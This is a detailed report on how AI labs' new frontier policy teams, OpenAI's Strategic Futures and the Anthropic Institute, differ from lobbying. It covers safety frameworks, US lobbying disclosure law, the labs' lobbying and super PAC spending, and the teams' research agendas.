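# Frontier policy teams inside AI labs, and how they differ from lobbying

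## Background: the policy jobs inside an AI company

A frontier policy team at a leading AI company works out what rules and institutions future AI systems will require, drawing on what the company's researchers know about those systems. The company usually also employs government affairs staff, including registered lobbyists, who represent it to lawmakers and officials on rules already under discussion. In 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, created a frontier policy team called Strategic Futures, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, created one called the Anthropic Institute.

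Frontier policy staff and lobbyists both write about AI policy, and both are paid by a company that the resulting rules would bind. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these companies work.

### What a lab knows before outsiders do

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their engineers train a model on large amounts of data instead of programming each ability, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. These tests are called capability evaluations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes an example. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, could help someone make a biological weapon, so it ran trials of how useful the model was to novices and checked how far the model could automate acquiring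 a pathogen.

A score of this kind means little without a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards are in place. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model at that level requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

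Labs publish their thresholds, testing rules and planned responses in a document called a safety framework. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with one. Nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because a California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are expected to define at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached, so they have to think ahead and describe an ability the model does not have.

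Labs are well placed to do this work, mainly because they have early access to new systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced AI systems exist first inside the company that builds them, where employees can use them for their own work before any customer sees them. Stix and colleagues expect that some of the strongest systems may never be released. Outsiders can test a model thoroughly once it is on sale, but until then they depend on what the lab chooses to tell them.

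Labs can also learn something about a model before they train it. By 2020, OpenAI researchers had found that language models improved smoothly as they grew, so results from small models indicated how well a larger one would predict text. Danny Hernandez, then a research scientist at OpenAI, explained this work to Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020) in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. The method gives a lab only a rough indication of what a larger model will be able to do, because predicting text is very different from a specific skill such as writing a working cyberattack. But the lab also knows its own plans, including how much computing power it intends to use on the next model and when.

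Another issue is the use of AI to build AI. In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its models were speeding up its own research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same weekend, the company's chief scientist warned of the dangers of that acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have written the account, and the warning carried weight partly because the chief scientist had seen the evidence behind it.

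Stix and colleagues treat this gap in knowledge as a governance problem in its own right. They propose that labs share information with selected government agencies about the abilities of internal systems and the tests and safeguards applied to them. A frontier policy team can also share some of this information outside the company, but in that case the company decides what to share.

### Five jobs that share a word

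Inside an AI lab, "policy" can mean a law, a rule for a chatbot, or the lab's safety framework, which METR calls a "frontier AI safety policy". The labs' job descriptions are a good guide to who does what.

- Government affairs staff represent the company to lawmakers and officials, and OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* is a post for someone who will manage relationships with members of the House and Senate and their aides.
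- Model policy staff write rules for how models behave, so that the holder of the post in OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* helps settle how a model should answer a request about, say, pathogen research.
- Risk testing under the safety framework belongs at OpenAI to the Preparedness team, whose work, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, includes "monitoring and predicting" the capabilities of frontier systems.
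- Policy researchers study what AI is doing to the economy and society, as when Anthropic seeks an analyst who will learn from customers how AI has changed their organizations and turn that into lessons for others.
- Frontier policy staff begin with what AI may be able to do later and ask what society should prepare, which is roughly how OpenAI's *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* describes a team that operates "like an internal think tank".

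The experience the labs look for distinguishes these jobs about as well as the duties do. OpenAI wants its congressional hire to have credibility with Republicans in the federal government and at least eight years of experience working with them. Anthropic has advertised a counterpart, *External Affairs, US Federal*, for someone with established relationships among House Democrats. The model policy post requires expertise in chemistry, biology or biosecurity, and the Preparedness post requires several years of research engineering. Anthropic's analyst needs a record of published policy work and enough technical understanding to read a research paper and question the researchers about it.

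Some policy jobs at AI companies overlap, though a biosecurity specialist who writes rules for a chatbot is easy to tell apart from a lobbyist. Forecasting is part of more than one job. OpenAI's Preparedness team predicts capabilities so that the company's own safeguards are ready in time, while a frontier policy team needs similar predictions to say what governments and other institutions should have ready. A single job can also include both policy research and frontier policy. The analyst in Anthropic's job posting might survey customers about changes that have already happened, or gather experts to draw up options for governments if economic growth in rich countries passes 10 percent a year. No rich country is growing nearly that fast, so the second project only makes sense as preparation for a world that more capable AI might produce.

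The boundary with government affairs matters most here, and Anthropic and OpenAI draw it differently. Anthropic keeps the functions in separate organizations. In March 2026 it announced the Institute under Jack Clark, one of its founders, and the expansion of a Public Policy organization under Sarah Heck. Heck's staff work on matters where the company already has a position, such as export controls and transparency rules. OpenAI lists its Strategic Futures program manager job under Global Affairs, which also employs the congressional lead. The two OpenAI jobs offer nearly the same pay, $250,000 to $280,000 for the program manager and $252,000 to $280,000 for the congressional lead, both with equity.

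Sharing a department with lobbyists is weak evidence by itself that a team lobbies, because OpenAI's Global Affairs department also hires people few would call lobbyists. One is a specialist in technical standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Agent Standards Specialist, Global Affairs* specifies that the positions this specialist develops are "not broad public-policy positions".

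Some jobs combine looking ahead with representing the company. OpenAI's *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* (2026) develops strategies to help governments prepare for more capable AI, which is very close to frontier policy, and represents OpenAI in sensitive meetings with policymakers, which is very close to government affairs. Anthropic's separate organizations do not entirely prevent this mixing. Its *Head of U.S. Federal Government Relations* has duties that include turning the company's technical research into "politically viable, actionable policy proposals", so an organization chart is not enough to tell whether a given memo is research or advocacy.

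### From trend lines to think tanks

Forecasting and policy were already closely linked at OpenAI in 2018, when it was a much smaller research organization. That April, Jack Clark, its strategy and communications director, addressed a House subcommittee on ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*).

A month later, OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis of the computing power used in the largest AI training runs. OpenAI found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the chip industry's traditional pace, would have produced a sevenfold increase. *AI and compute* called foresight "essential to responsible policymaking" and argued that it was better to get ahead of such trends than to react late.

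In a later addendum they were more specific, suggesting that policymakers consider more funding for academic work because some kinds of AI research were becoming too expensive for universities. They noted that OpenAI had already asked Congress for this in testimony. The same short document therefore contained a measurement, a cautious forecast and a request to legislators. By June 2019 Clark was policy director, and he appeared before the House science committee in that role (Clark, 2019, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*).

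OpenAI also had a team called Foresight, which sat among its safety teams rather than in policy. Hernandez, a member, described it to Koehler and colleagues as mostly former physicists who wanted to understand the science of machine learning and its large trends. Its intended audiences included policymakers, researchers, people in industry and people deciding whether to work on AI. Much of its work studied past progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, newer methods could match the performance of a 2012 image-recognition system with 44 times less computing power. Hernandez and Brown presented measurements like this as critical for policymakers, who were hearing wildly different claims about how fast AI was moving.

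Foresight was therefore loosely tied to policy. Its researchers produced numbers but did not draft laws. Hernandez thought governments should consider giving academics large amounts of computing power, since otherwise nobody outside industry could check industry's research. He also noted that the chief executive of a chip company could show investors the same graph as proof of demand. He called AI progress "one of the fuzzier things I've ever tried to measure".

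Hernandez and Brown, working in a neighboring field, warned readers about one of the trends they cited as a comparison. The head of a software company had designed the test and done the analysis himself, and he had an incentive to show a lot of progress. A lab that publishes forecasts about AI is in much the same position.

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 analysis, and Clark soon left and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's job postings still list "AI & Compute" among the research its team did before the company existed.

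ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and governments began to take general-purpose AI seriously from 2023. The labs now faced actual bills and regulations, and they built up staff to deal with them. Meanwhile, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in 2024 when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left the company. He listed more freedom to publish as one of his reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*.

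Anthropic's recruitment shows how much government affairs had grown by late 2025. That November, the company was seeking a head of federal government relations with at least fifteen years of experience, whose job was "winning on critical AI policy, legislation, and regulation". The duties included enlarging the team, breaking policy goals into quarterly milestones and running a political engagement program, with support for federal candidates. Anthropic's *Join our team* also listed four regional leads for state and local affairs, one each for the Midwest, Northeast, South and West. The March 2026 announcement added plans for a first office in Washington.

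The frontier policy teams of 2026 arrived alongside this expansion. OpenAI also named a chief futurist, announcing the role in its Global Affairs newsletter. *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* promised "seeing around corners" so that policymakers and others could begin addressing problems early.

Forecasting thus came back to the labs when they had far more at stake in Washington than in 2018. A team that prepares for what next year's models can do may have no bill to support or oppose, and it may reach conclusions that would cost its employer money. It may also shape what legislators see as the problem, long before a lobbyist asks to meet with them about a solution. Whether this work differs from lobbying or is a new, earlier form of it depends on what these teams do with their knowledge and what the company lets them say.

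## What lobbying is, and how much of it AI labs do

US federal law defines lobbying fairly exactly, and much of what a frontier policy team does falls close to the edge of that definition. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists, or the organizations that employ them, to register and report what they do, but it does not forbid anyone to lobby. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains how the congressional offices that collect the reports interpret the Act. The guidance has no legal force, and federal prosecutors in Washington enforce the Act.

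### The legal test

Under the Act, a lobbying contact is any oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about subjects that include federal legislation, regulations, government programs and contracts. A company with its own lobbyists counts as its own client. "Legislation" includes proposals for legislation, so no bill has to exist. An Anthropic employee who asks a senator's aide for a law on models that nobody has trained yet is making a lobbying contact, just as a colleague is who asks for an amendment to a bill due for a vote next week.

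Who the employee talks to matters more. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the top ranks of the departments, political appointees at lower levels, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants are not covered, even senior ones. A lab's researchers could therefore spend a week explaining a capability forecast to career scientists at the Department of Commerce without making a lobbying contact.

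The Act also has a broader category, lobbying activities, which includes preparation for lobbying contacts. Research counts if its author intended it, at the time of writing, for use in such contacts. Suppose an analyst at a lab writes a paper on biosecurity rules for general readers, and six months later a lobbyist takes it to a meeting in the Senate. The analyst's work was not a lobbying activity, but it would have been if the lobbyist had requested the paper for that meeting. The paper could be identical in both cases, so an outsider would have little chance of proving whether the work was a lobbying activity.

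An individual is a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. The U.S. House of Representatives gives the example of two lawyers serving one client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time on lobbying activities, and the other spends 25 percent of his time on them but never contacts an official, so neither is a lobbyist. Similarly, a frontier policy researcher could brief congressional aides every month for years without having to be listed as a lobbyist, provided the briefings and the preparation for them took up less than 20 percent of their working time.

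An organization with in-house lobbyists has to register once its lobbying expenses pass $16,000 in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm has to register once its income from a client passes $3,500 in a quarter. Both amounts date from January 2025, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* explains that they change every four years. The large labs are far above them. A registered lab uses the 20 percent test to decide which employees it must name, but its total lobbying expenses still include the cost of other employees' supporting work.

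Each quarter, a registered company must file a report with:

- an estimate of its lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000 and including what it paid outside firms;
- the issues it lobbied on, with bill numbers where practicable;
- the chambers of Congress and the agencies it contacted;
- the names of its in-house lobbyists, and for new ones any covered government post they held in the previous 20 years.

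In its lobbying filings, Anthropic does not have to name the officials it met, say which side it took, or divide its spending among the issues. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the filings how much it spends lobbying on safety standards and how much on military contracts.

The European Union's transparency register covers more of what a frontier policy team does. The European Parliament, Council and Commission set its current rules in a 2021 agreement, which applies to activities intended to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. Position papers, surveys, open letters, conferences and research all count if they have that aim, and the register has no equivalent of the 20 percent test. Registered organizations estimate their costs each year and list the EU proposals they are trying to influence. However, organizations only have to register if they want certain kinds of access,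 such as meetings with commissioners, so one that only publishes papers has much less reason to sign up.

### Three accounts of how lobbying works

The legal definition of lobbying covers who has to report, not why companies spend money on it or what they get for it. Political scientists and economists have offered three main explanations, which lead to different expectations about a frontier policy team.

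The oldest account of lobbying treats it as an exchange of favors. In *Protection for Sale* (1994), the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modeled industries that offer a government political contributions that depend on the trade policy it chooses. The government picks the policy that maximizes contributions plus general welfare multiplied by a fixed weight. The smaller that weight, the less an industry has to pay for a policy that benefits it at everyone else's expense. If lobbying works like this, lobbyists will concentrate on decisions that are worth a lot to their client and that a particular official can deliver soon, because no court will enforce such a trade and an official who promises something for three years from now may be out of office by then.

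Another explanation is persuasion. In *Lobbying and Asymmetric Information* (1992), Jan Potters and Frans van Winden studied an interest group that knows something a policymaker does not. The policymaker knows that the group has a stake in the outcome, and so has to work out when to believe it. The group's message can still be informative if the two sides want similar enough things, or if sending it costs so much that the group would send it only if it were true. Persuasion should be most common on technical questions where officials have not made up their minds. It can start before anyone drafts a bill, since people have often formed a view of the problem by then, but busy officials tend to pay attention only when they have something to decide.

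Neither account easily explains the common observation that lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. There should be little point in paying or persuading someone who will vote your way anyway. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbyists help these allies get more done. They treated a legislator's small staff and limited hours like a household budget, in which more work on one issue means less on another. A lobbyist who supplies free research, draft text and intelligence about other members' votes lets the legislator make more progress on an issue without changing their opinions or working more hours. On this view, lobbyists will choose issues on which they have willing allies who are short of staff, and will work to those allies' timetable. That can be long, because a committed legislator may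 reintroduce a bill for years before it has a chance of passing.

Exchange alone would give a lab little reason to fund a frontier policy team, since a proposal about next year's models offers officials little that they want today. Persuasion is a more obvious reason, because the team has information about future models that officials lack. The subsidy account may fit best. A legislator who already worries about AI, but has only one overworked aide for the subject, would find a well-researched draft law very useful. A lab could therefore have a real effect on legislation without changing anyone's mind, by making some proposals much easier to work on than others.

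### What the labs spend

Anthropic began lobbying the federal government only in 2023, when it spent $210,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026). It now spends more than that in a typical two weeks. The exact figures for the first quarter of 2026 are in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026), and those for the second quarter are in Quartz (2026).

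| Federal lobbying, 2026 ($ million) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1.56 | 1.02 | 7.1 |
| April to June | 1.97 | 1.20 | 5.99 |
| July to September | above 1.97 | above 1.20 | 5.9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each roughly doubled their lobbying spending in the year after the second quarter of 2025, when Anthropic spent $910,000 and OpenAI's for-profit arm spent $620,000, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Meta's spending has hardly grown. It was $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $5.9 million a year later, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Meta still spent nearly twice as much in the second quarter of 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Google, the parent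 of Google DeepMind, spent $3.57 million that quarter. But Google and Meta also lobby on children's online safety, privacy and many other issues, so their totals are a poor measure of how much they lobby about frontier AI.

The third-quarter figures for the two labs are less certain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent on the previous quarter. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 ore, put the same three companies' total at almost $6 million and reported that each had set its own record.

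The lower figure fits the companies' earlier reports better. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI together reported $3.17 million for that quarter, and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*), so the three cannot have spent much more than $5.1 million in total. Double counting may explain the difference. A company's total already includes its payments to outside lobbying firms, so adding those firms' own reports counts that money twice.

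The issues listed in the filings reveal more about the labs' work than the spending totals do. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models in classified settings. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that its filing for that quarter listed military procurement, supply chain risk, "acceptable use policy", export controls, energy infrastructure and permitting. In June the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's models went offline while it negotiated. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that its second-quarter filing listed export controls again, along with cybersecurity, AI safety standards, health care, and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program. Anthropic's lobbyists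 met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury.

OpenAI's list was shorter and changed less. It included copyright, cybersecurity, and cloud computing and infrastructure in both quarters, and OpenAI added privacy in the second. Gold reports that the labs were also discussing antitrust by the third quarter.

Nearly everything on these lists was a current problem for the company when it filed. The main exception is safety standards, which could easily concern future models, but the filings are too brief to show whether they did. The exchange account would predict roughly this pattern, though any theory would predict that a company facing the loss of its government contracts would lobby about them. The lists do suggest that the labs' registered lobbyists work mostly on current problems, which leaves room for another team to work on later ones.

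### Political donations

Campaign donations do not legally count as lobbying, and they are disclosed through a separate system run by the Federal Election Commission. A company may not give its own money to a candidate for federal office, but it can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, a committee that campaigns for or against candidates without coordinating with them. By July 2026, the AI industry had committed at least $265 million to super PACs ahead of the midterm elections, according to Quartz. This is far more than the labs' lobbying budgets.

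*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic made two donations totaling $40 million, including $20 million in late July, to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. The total is more than eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. As part of a $10 million effort by groups linked to Anthropic, Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee backing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress and lost his primary.

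Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors the AI industry, campaigned against Bores. News reports often call it "OpenAI-linked", and the link is largely personal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among the super PAC's biggest funders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The Brockmans have also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. This is the couple's own money, not OpenAI's, whereas the $40 million came from Anthropic itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also personally donated $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

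Whether a donation comes from the company or from an executive matters for a frontier policy team. A company's donation commits the company to a political side, and a staff member may then have to publish research while their employer backs that side. An executive's personal donation is more ambiguous, because legislators are unlikely to forget that the man funding a campaign against them is also president of OpenAI, even if the money is his own.

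Anthropic's $40 million is a large sum in support of regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Critics in Congress suspect that Anthropic, as a leading company, wants rules that would burden its competitors.

### What the filings leave out

Federal lobbying reports do not cover lobbying in the states, where Anthropic and OpenAI have been on opposite sides. Munis reports that in Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill to shield frontier developers from liability for certain disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic supported a different bill, which would require developers to publish safety plans and set up a system for reporting incidents.

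Advice about how to influence officials often goes unreported as well. TurbineOne, a defense AI company, pays the Washington firm Forbes Tate Partners to help with its AI messaging. The firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees stay private. Bloomberg Government says the total spent on AI influence is impossible to quantify because it also includes spending on public relations companies, specialist advisers and in-house staff.

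For frontier policy teams, though, the exceptions written into the Act are probably more important. The following are not lobbying contacts:

- testimony to a congressional committee, which would include Jack Clark's appearances for OpenAI in 2018 and 2019;
- a written answer to an official's request for specific information;
- a response to an agency's public call for comments;
- a speech, article or other publication available to the public.

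A communication that falls under one of these exceptions still counts as a lobbying activity if it supports a lobbying contact, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. But a team that publishes its research, testifies when invited and replies in writing when officials ask for information could greatly influence AI policy without ever making a lobbying contact.

The exceptions are reasonable because, without them, anyone who wrote an article about a bill might have to consider whether to register. Anyone can also read a published paper and argue with it, unlike what is said in a private meeting. Public writing can still move policy quickly. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay that called on the AI industry to slow AI development. Publishing it was not a lobbying contact, even if members of Congress read it. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down, and on September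 29 leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

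## What a frontier policy team is

No law defines a frontier policy team, and the labs have no common name for one. Such a team is easiest to define by comparing it with government affairs on six features.

| Feature | Frontier policy team | Government affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Abilities that AI systems do not have yet, and their likely effects | Bills, rules and contracts already under discussion |
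| Time horizon | From the next models to the distant future | The current legislative session, budget or rulemaking |
| Evidence | Test results, usage data and researchers' forecasts | Officials' positions, likely votes and the cost to the company |
| Audience | The company's own leaders, as well as governments and the public | Mainly lawmakers and officials |
| Reporting line | An executive outside government affairs | The head of government affairs |
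| Measure of success | Forecasts prove right, and workable proposals exist when an ability arrives | Laws and decisions go the company's way |

A team need not have all six features to count, and some are better guides than others.

Subject matter is a weaker guide than it seems to whether a team does frontier policy or government affairs. Government affairs staff spend much of their time on present concerns, but their work can also cover frontier safety. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda through its Global Affairs department that included youth safety, deepfakes and energy as well as the safety of frontier models. In early November, the newest posts on the department's news page, OpenAI's *Global Affairs*, were about AI infrastructure and the electricity grid.

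But Global Affairs also writes about AI that nobody has built. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers policy ideas for the move toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In September the department published OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. When OpenAI introduced its chief futurist in the department's newsletter, it urged governments not to wait for firm data before responding to AI. Someone sorting these documents by topic alone would mistakenly credit them all to a frontier policy team.

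The evidence a frontier policy team uses distinguishes it more clearly from a lobbying team. A lobbyist needs to know which committee members are undecided and what a clause would cost the company, while a frontier policy team needs to know what an unreleased model did in last week's tests. Its staff must therefore be able to question the researchers who ran those tests. Without that access, they would know little more than a university think tank does, and there would be little point in having them inside a lab.

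Government affairs staff work mostly with people outside the company, though they advise their own leaders about what legislators will accept. A frontier policy team also makes proposals to the company about its own conduct, such as which safeguards to adopt before a new model is ready.

A team's reporting line matters because the person at the top can redirect the team's work. Suppose a team concludes that next year's models will need a rule that the company's lobbyists are fighting. A manager whose job is to defeat that rule has an obvious reason to delay the team's paper. A chief strategist or head of research has less reason to, though they also work for the company.

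Success is the hardest feature to observe. A lobbyist can point to a vote, while a frontier policy team may do excellent work on an AI ability that arrives three years later than expected. Companies also set goals that both kinds of staff can claim to serve. Anthropic (2026) uses an annual Public Benefit Report to assess itself against five aims, including that AI safety becomes a universal practice "backstopped by law". A lobbyist who gets a safety bill passed and a researcher who works out what the bill should require would both contribute to that aim.

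### OpenAI's Strategic Futures

OpenAI hired Dean Ball to lead Strategic Futures, a small new team that reports to Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. Ball had been a senior AI adviser at the White House, where he was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan. He announced the job in June 2026 in *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and started on July 6.

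Ball described the remit as "frontier AI policy", which he divided into catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, the effect of AI on jobs, and relations between the labs, governments and society. The work covers both public policy, including proposals for legislation, and governance inside OpenAI. He listed the company's technical staff, the Preparedness team, lawyers and executives as collaborators, along with policy staff from National Security and Global Affairs.

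Even before he joined, Ball expected the labs themselves to shape, and sometimes make, many of the most important decisions about governing frontier AI. The internal half of the remit follows from that view. If he is right, a proposal addressed only to Congress would miss some of the people who matter most. Kwon seems to want this kind of advice. He told Axios that the two would not always agree and that OpenAI would benefit from having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking" (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*). Axios also saw an advantage for OpenAI in Washington, because Ball knows government.

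OpenAI calls the team an internal think tank but advertises its program manager job under Global Affairs, alongside the lobbyists' jobs. The program manager's duties include coordinating with Global Affairs, Legal, Research and other departments, which suggests the team isn't simply part of Global Affairs. The job's placement there may reflect how OpenAI organizes its recruitment. Kwon's position above the team is better evidence of who directs it, although a chief strategy officer also has to think about the company's political interests.

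OpenAI describes the team as focused on research and writing, and as drawing on law, economics, political science and history. The team is not mainly technical, and Ball wrote that applicants needed no expertise in machine learning or even in AI policy. This range of backgrounds gives his staff a wide range of ideas about institutions, but also leaves them heavily dependent on OpenAI's researchers to tell them what the next models will do.

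The team's main public output so far is a blog called Intelligence Age, which opened on August 20. In the launch post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) set the team the overarching question of how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency once AI becomes powerful enough to transform it.

Ball argues that rulers have always needed very large numbers of people to cooperate. Soldiers and police had to be willing to serve and workers to pay taxes, so the state had to bargain with them. Autonomous machines could soon replace many soldiers, police and officials, and a government that drew its revenue from data centers would have less need to tax people's work. People might then still vote but have very little power. Ball considers this the largest and most serious category of risk from AI in the long run.

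Ball wants a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest, but he doesn't conclude that AI should be as decentralized as possible. He thinks it would be a failure if any malicious person could easily harm thousands of others, and equally a failure if people had little control over the tools they use.

Ball's most specific principle is "bounded legibility". When an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' safety or property, the action should be traceable to a responsible person or organization, but people should still be able to use AI anonymously in many settings. Ball accepts that his principles are in tension. A legislator enacting bounded legibility would still have to decide which actions are high-stakes, who keeps the records and when an investigator may see them.

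Some of the principles would suit OpenAI. Ball wants collective action against serious risks to be "as narrow and modest as possible", as would a company hoping for light regulation. But he also writes that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy, which a lobbyist for a leading AI company would be less likely to volunteer.

On November 10, the index of OpenAI's blog *Intelligence Age* listed three posts. Two are by Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, OpenAI employees who write about the future economy. The first, as 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology) reported in *OpenAI员工长文：AI 时代的文明岔路*, is about what happens when AI produces new ideas faster than laboratories, factories and power systems can use them. The second, *The future of the firm*, asks whether companies will shrink or widen as AI enters the org chart, and whether differences in pay will grow. Asirvatham and Mokski describe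 the blog as a platform for "independent voices", so their essays are weaker evidence of what Ball's own team does.

Ball published another post on November 18, adapted from a lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he criticized the AI industry's unspoken assumption that machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments. He thinks people who hold it have overestimated how fast this will happen, because they would probably have expected AI as capable as today's to have caused far more unemployment by now. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that much of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people.

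These essays are closer to political theory than to draft legislation. OpenAI has published much more concrete proposals under its own name. For example, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, and companies that host or deploy AI models, to secure the systems they control. Strategic Futures may well have contributed to documents like this, since its remit includes legislation. The essays show how Ball thinks, but the team's unsigned work inside OpenAI could be more important.

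### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic's Institute began in March 2026 and is considerably larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put its staff at around 30. They came from three existing research teams:

- the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do;
- Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI and how it affects them;
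- Economic Research, which tracks the effects of AI on jobs and the economy.

Jack Clark, who leads the Institute, became Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit. At the launch, Anthropic said the Institute was also working on two newer efforts, one on forecasting AI progress and the other on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. Matt Botvinick, a former Google DeepMind research director, leads its work on AI and the rule of law. The economist Anton Korinek came from the University of Virginia to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had worked at OpenAI, was to connect the economic research to the training of Anthropic's models, an unusually direct link between social research and engineering.

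In the same announcement, Anthropic expanded its separate Public Policy organization under Sarah Heck, who had previously worked at the payments company Stripe and the White House National Security Council. Besides export controls and transparency, her staff work on two subjects related to the company's physical growth: infrastructure investment and protecting households from higher electricity bills. Unlike Heck's staff, the Institute, at least on paper, starts with questions the company has not yet answered.

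The Institute's research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, has four areas. The first, economic diffusion, covers who adopts AI and what happens to jobs, productivity and wealth. One question is whether AI companies and governments could control how quickly AI spreads through each sector, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. Another is how people would become experts if AI took over the junior work that lawyers and programmers now learn from.

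The second area is threats and resilience. It includes whether AI gives attackers a lasting advantage over defenders, and whether governments and AI companies need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The third area, AI systems in the wild, concerns what happens when people and organizations use AI. Researchers will ask what happens to public beliefs when much of a population consults the same few models, and whether existing law can cover autonomous agents, perhaps by borrowing from naval law on abandoned ships.

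The fourth area is AI-driven research and development, where a lab's inside knowledge is most useful. Anthropic wants to find ways to measure the overall speed of AI research, partly for early warning of recursive self-improvement. It also plans to study how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid improvement in which AI systems keep building better ones. The drill would test how lab executives, boards and governments make decisions. Another question is who should have the power to slow such a process down.

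Much of the Institute's existing work, however, measures the present. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* features a study in which nearly 81,000 users described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. Anthropic's *Economics* highlights the Economic Index, which tracks AI use across the economy, and scenarios for the economy's future. Data on current use can give early warning of disruption, and Anthropic says it wants the Index to do so. But a survey of this year's users is not frontier policy by itself, so the Institute is better described as a large research organization with a frontier policy team inside it.

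Anthropic says the Institute will also influence the company. Its examples are publishing data that would otherwise have stayed private and releasing technology differently because of research on cyber threats. These are real effects, but neither involves a decision not to build something. Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to become an important input for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep the company acting for humanity's long-term benefit. Institute staff developed the agenda with the Trust, so the Trust had a say in which questions the Institute would study.

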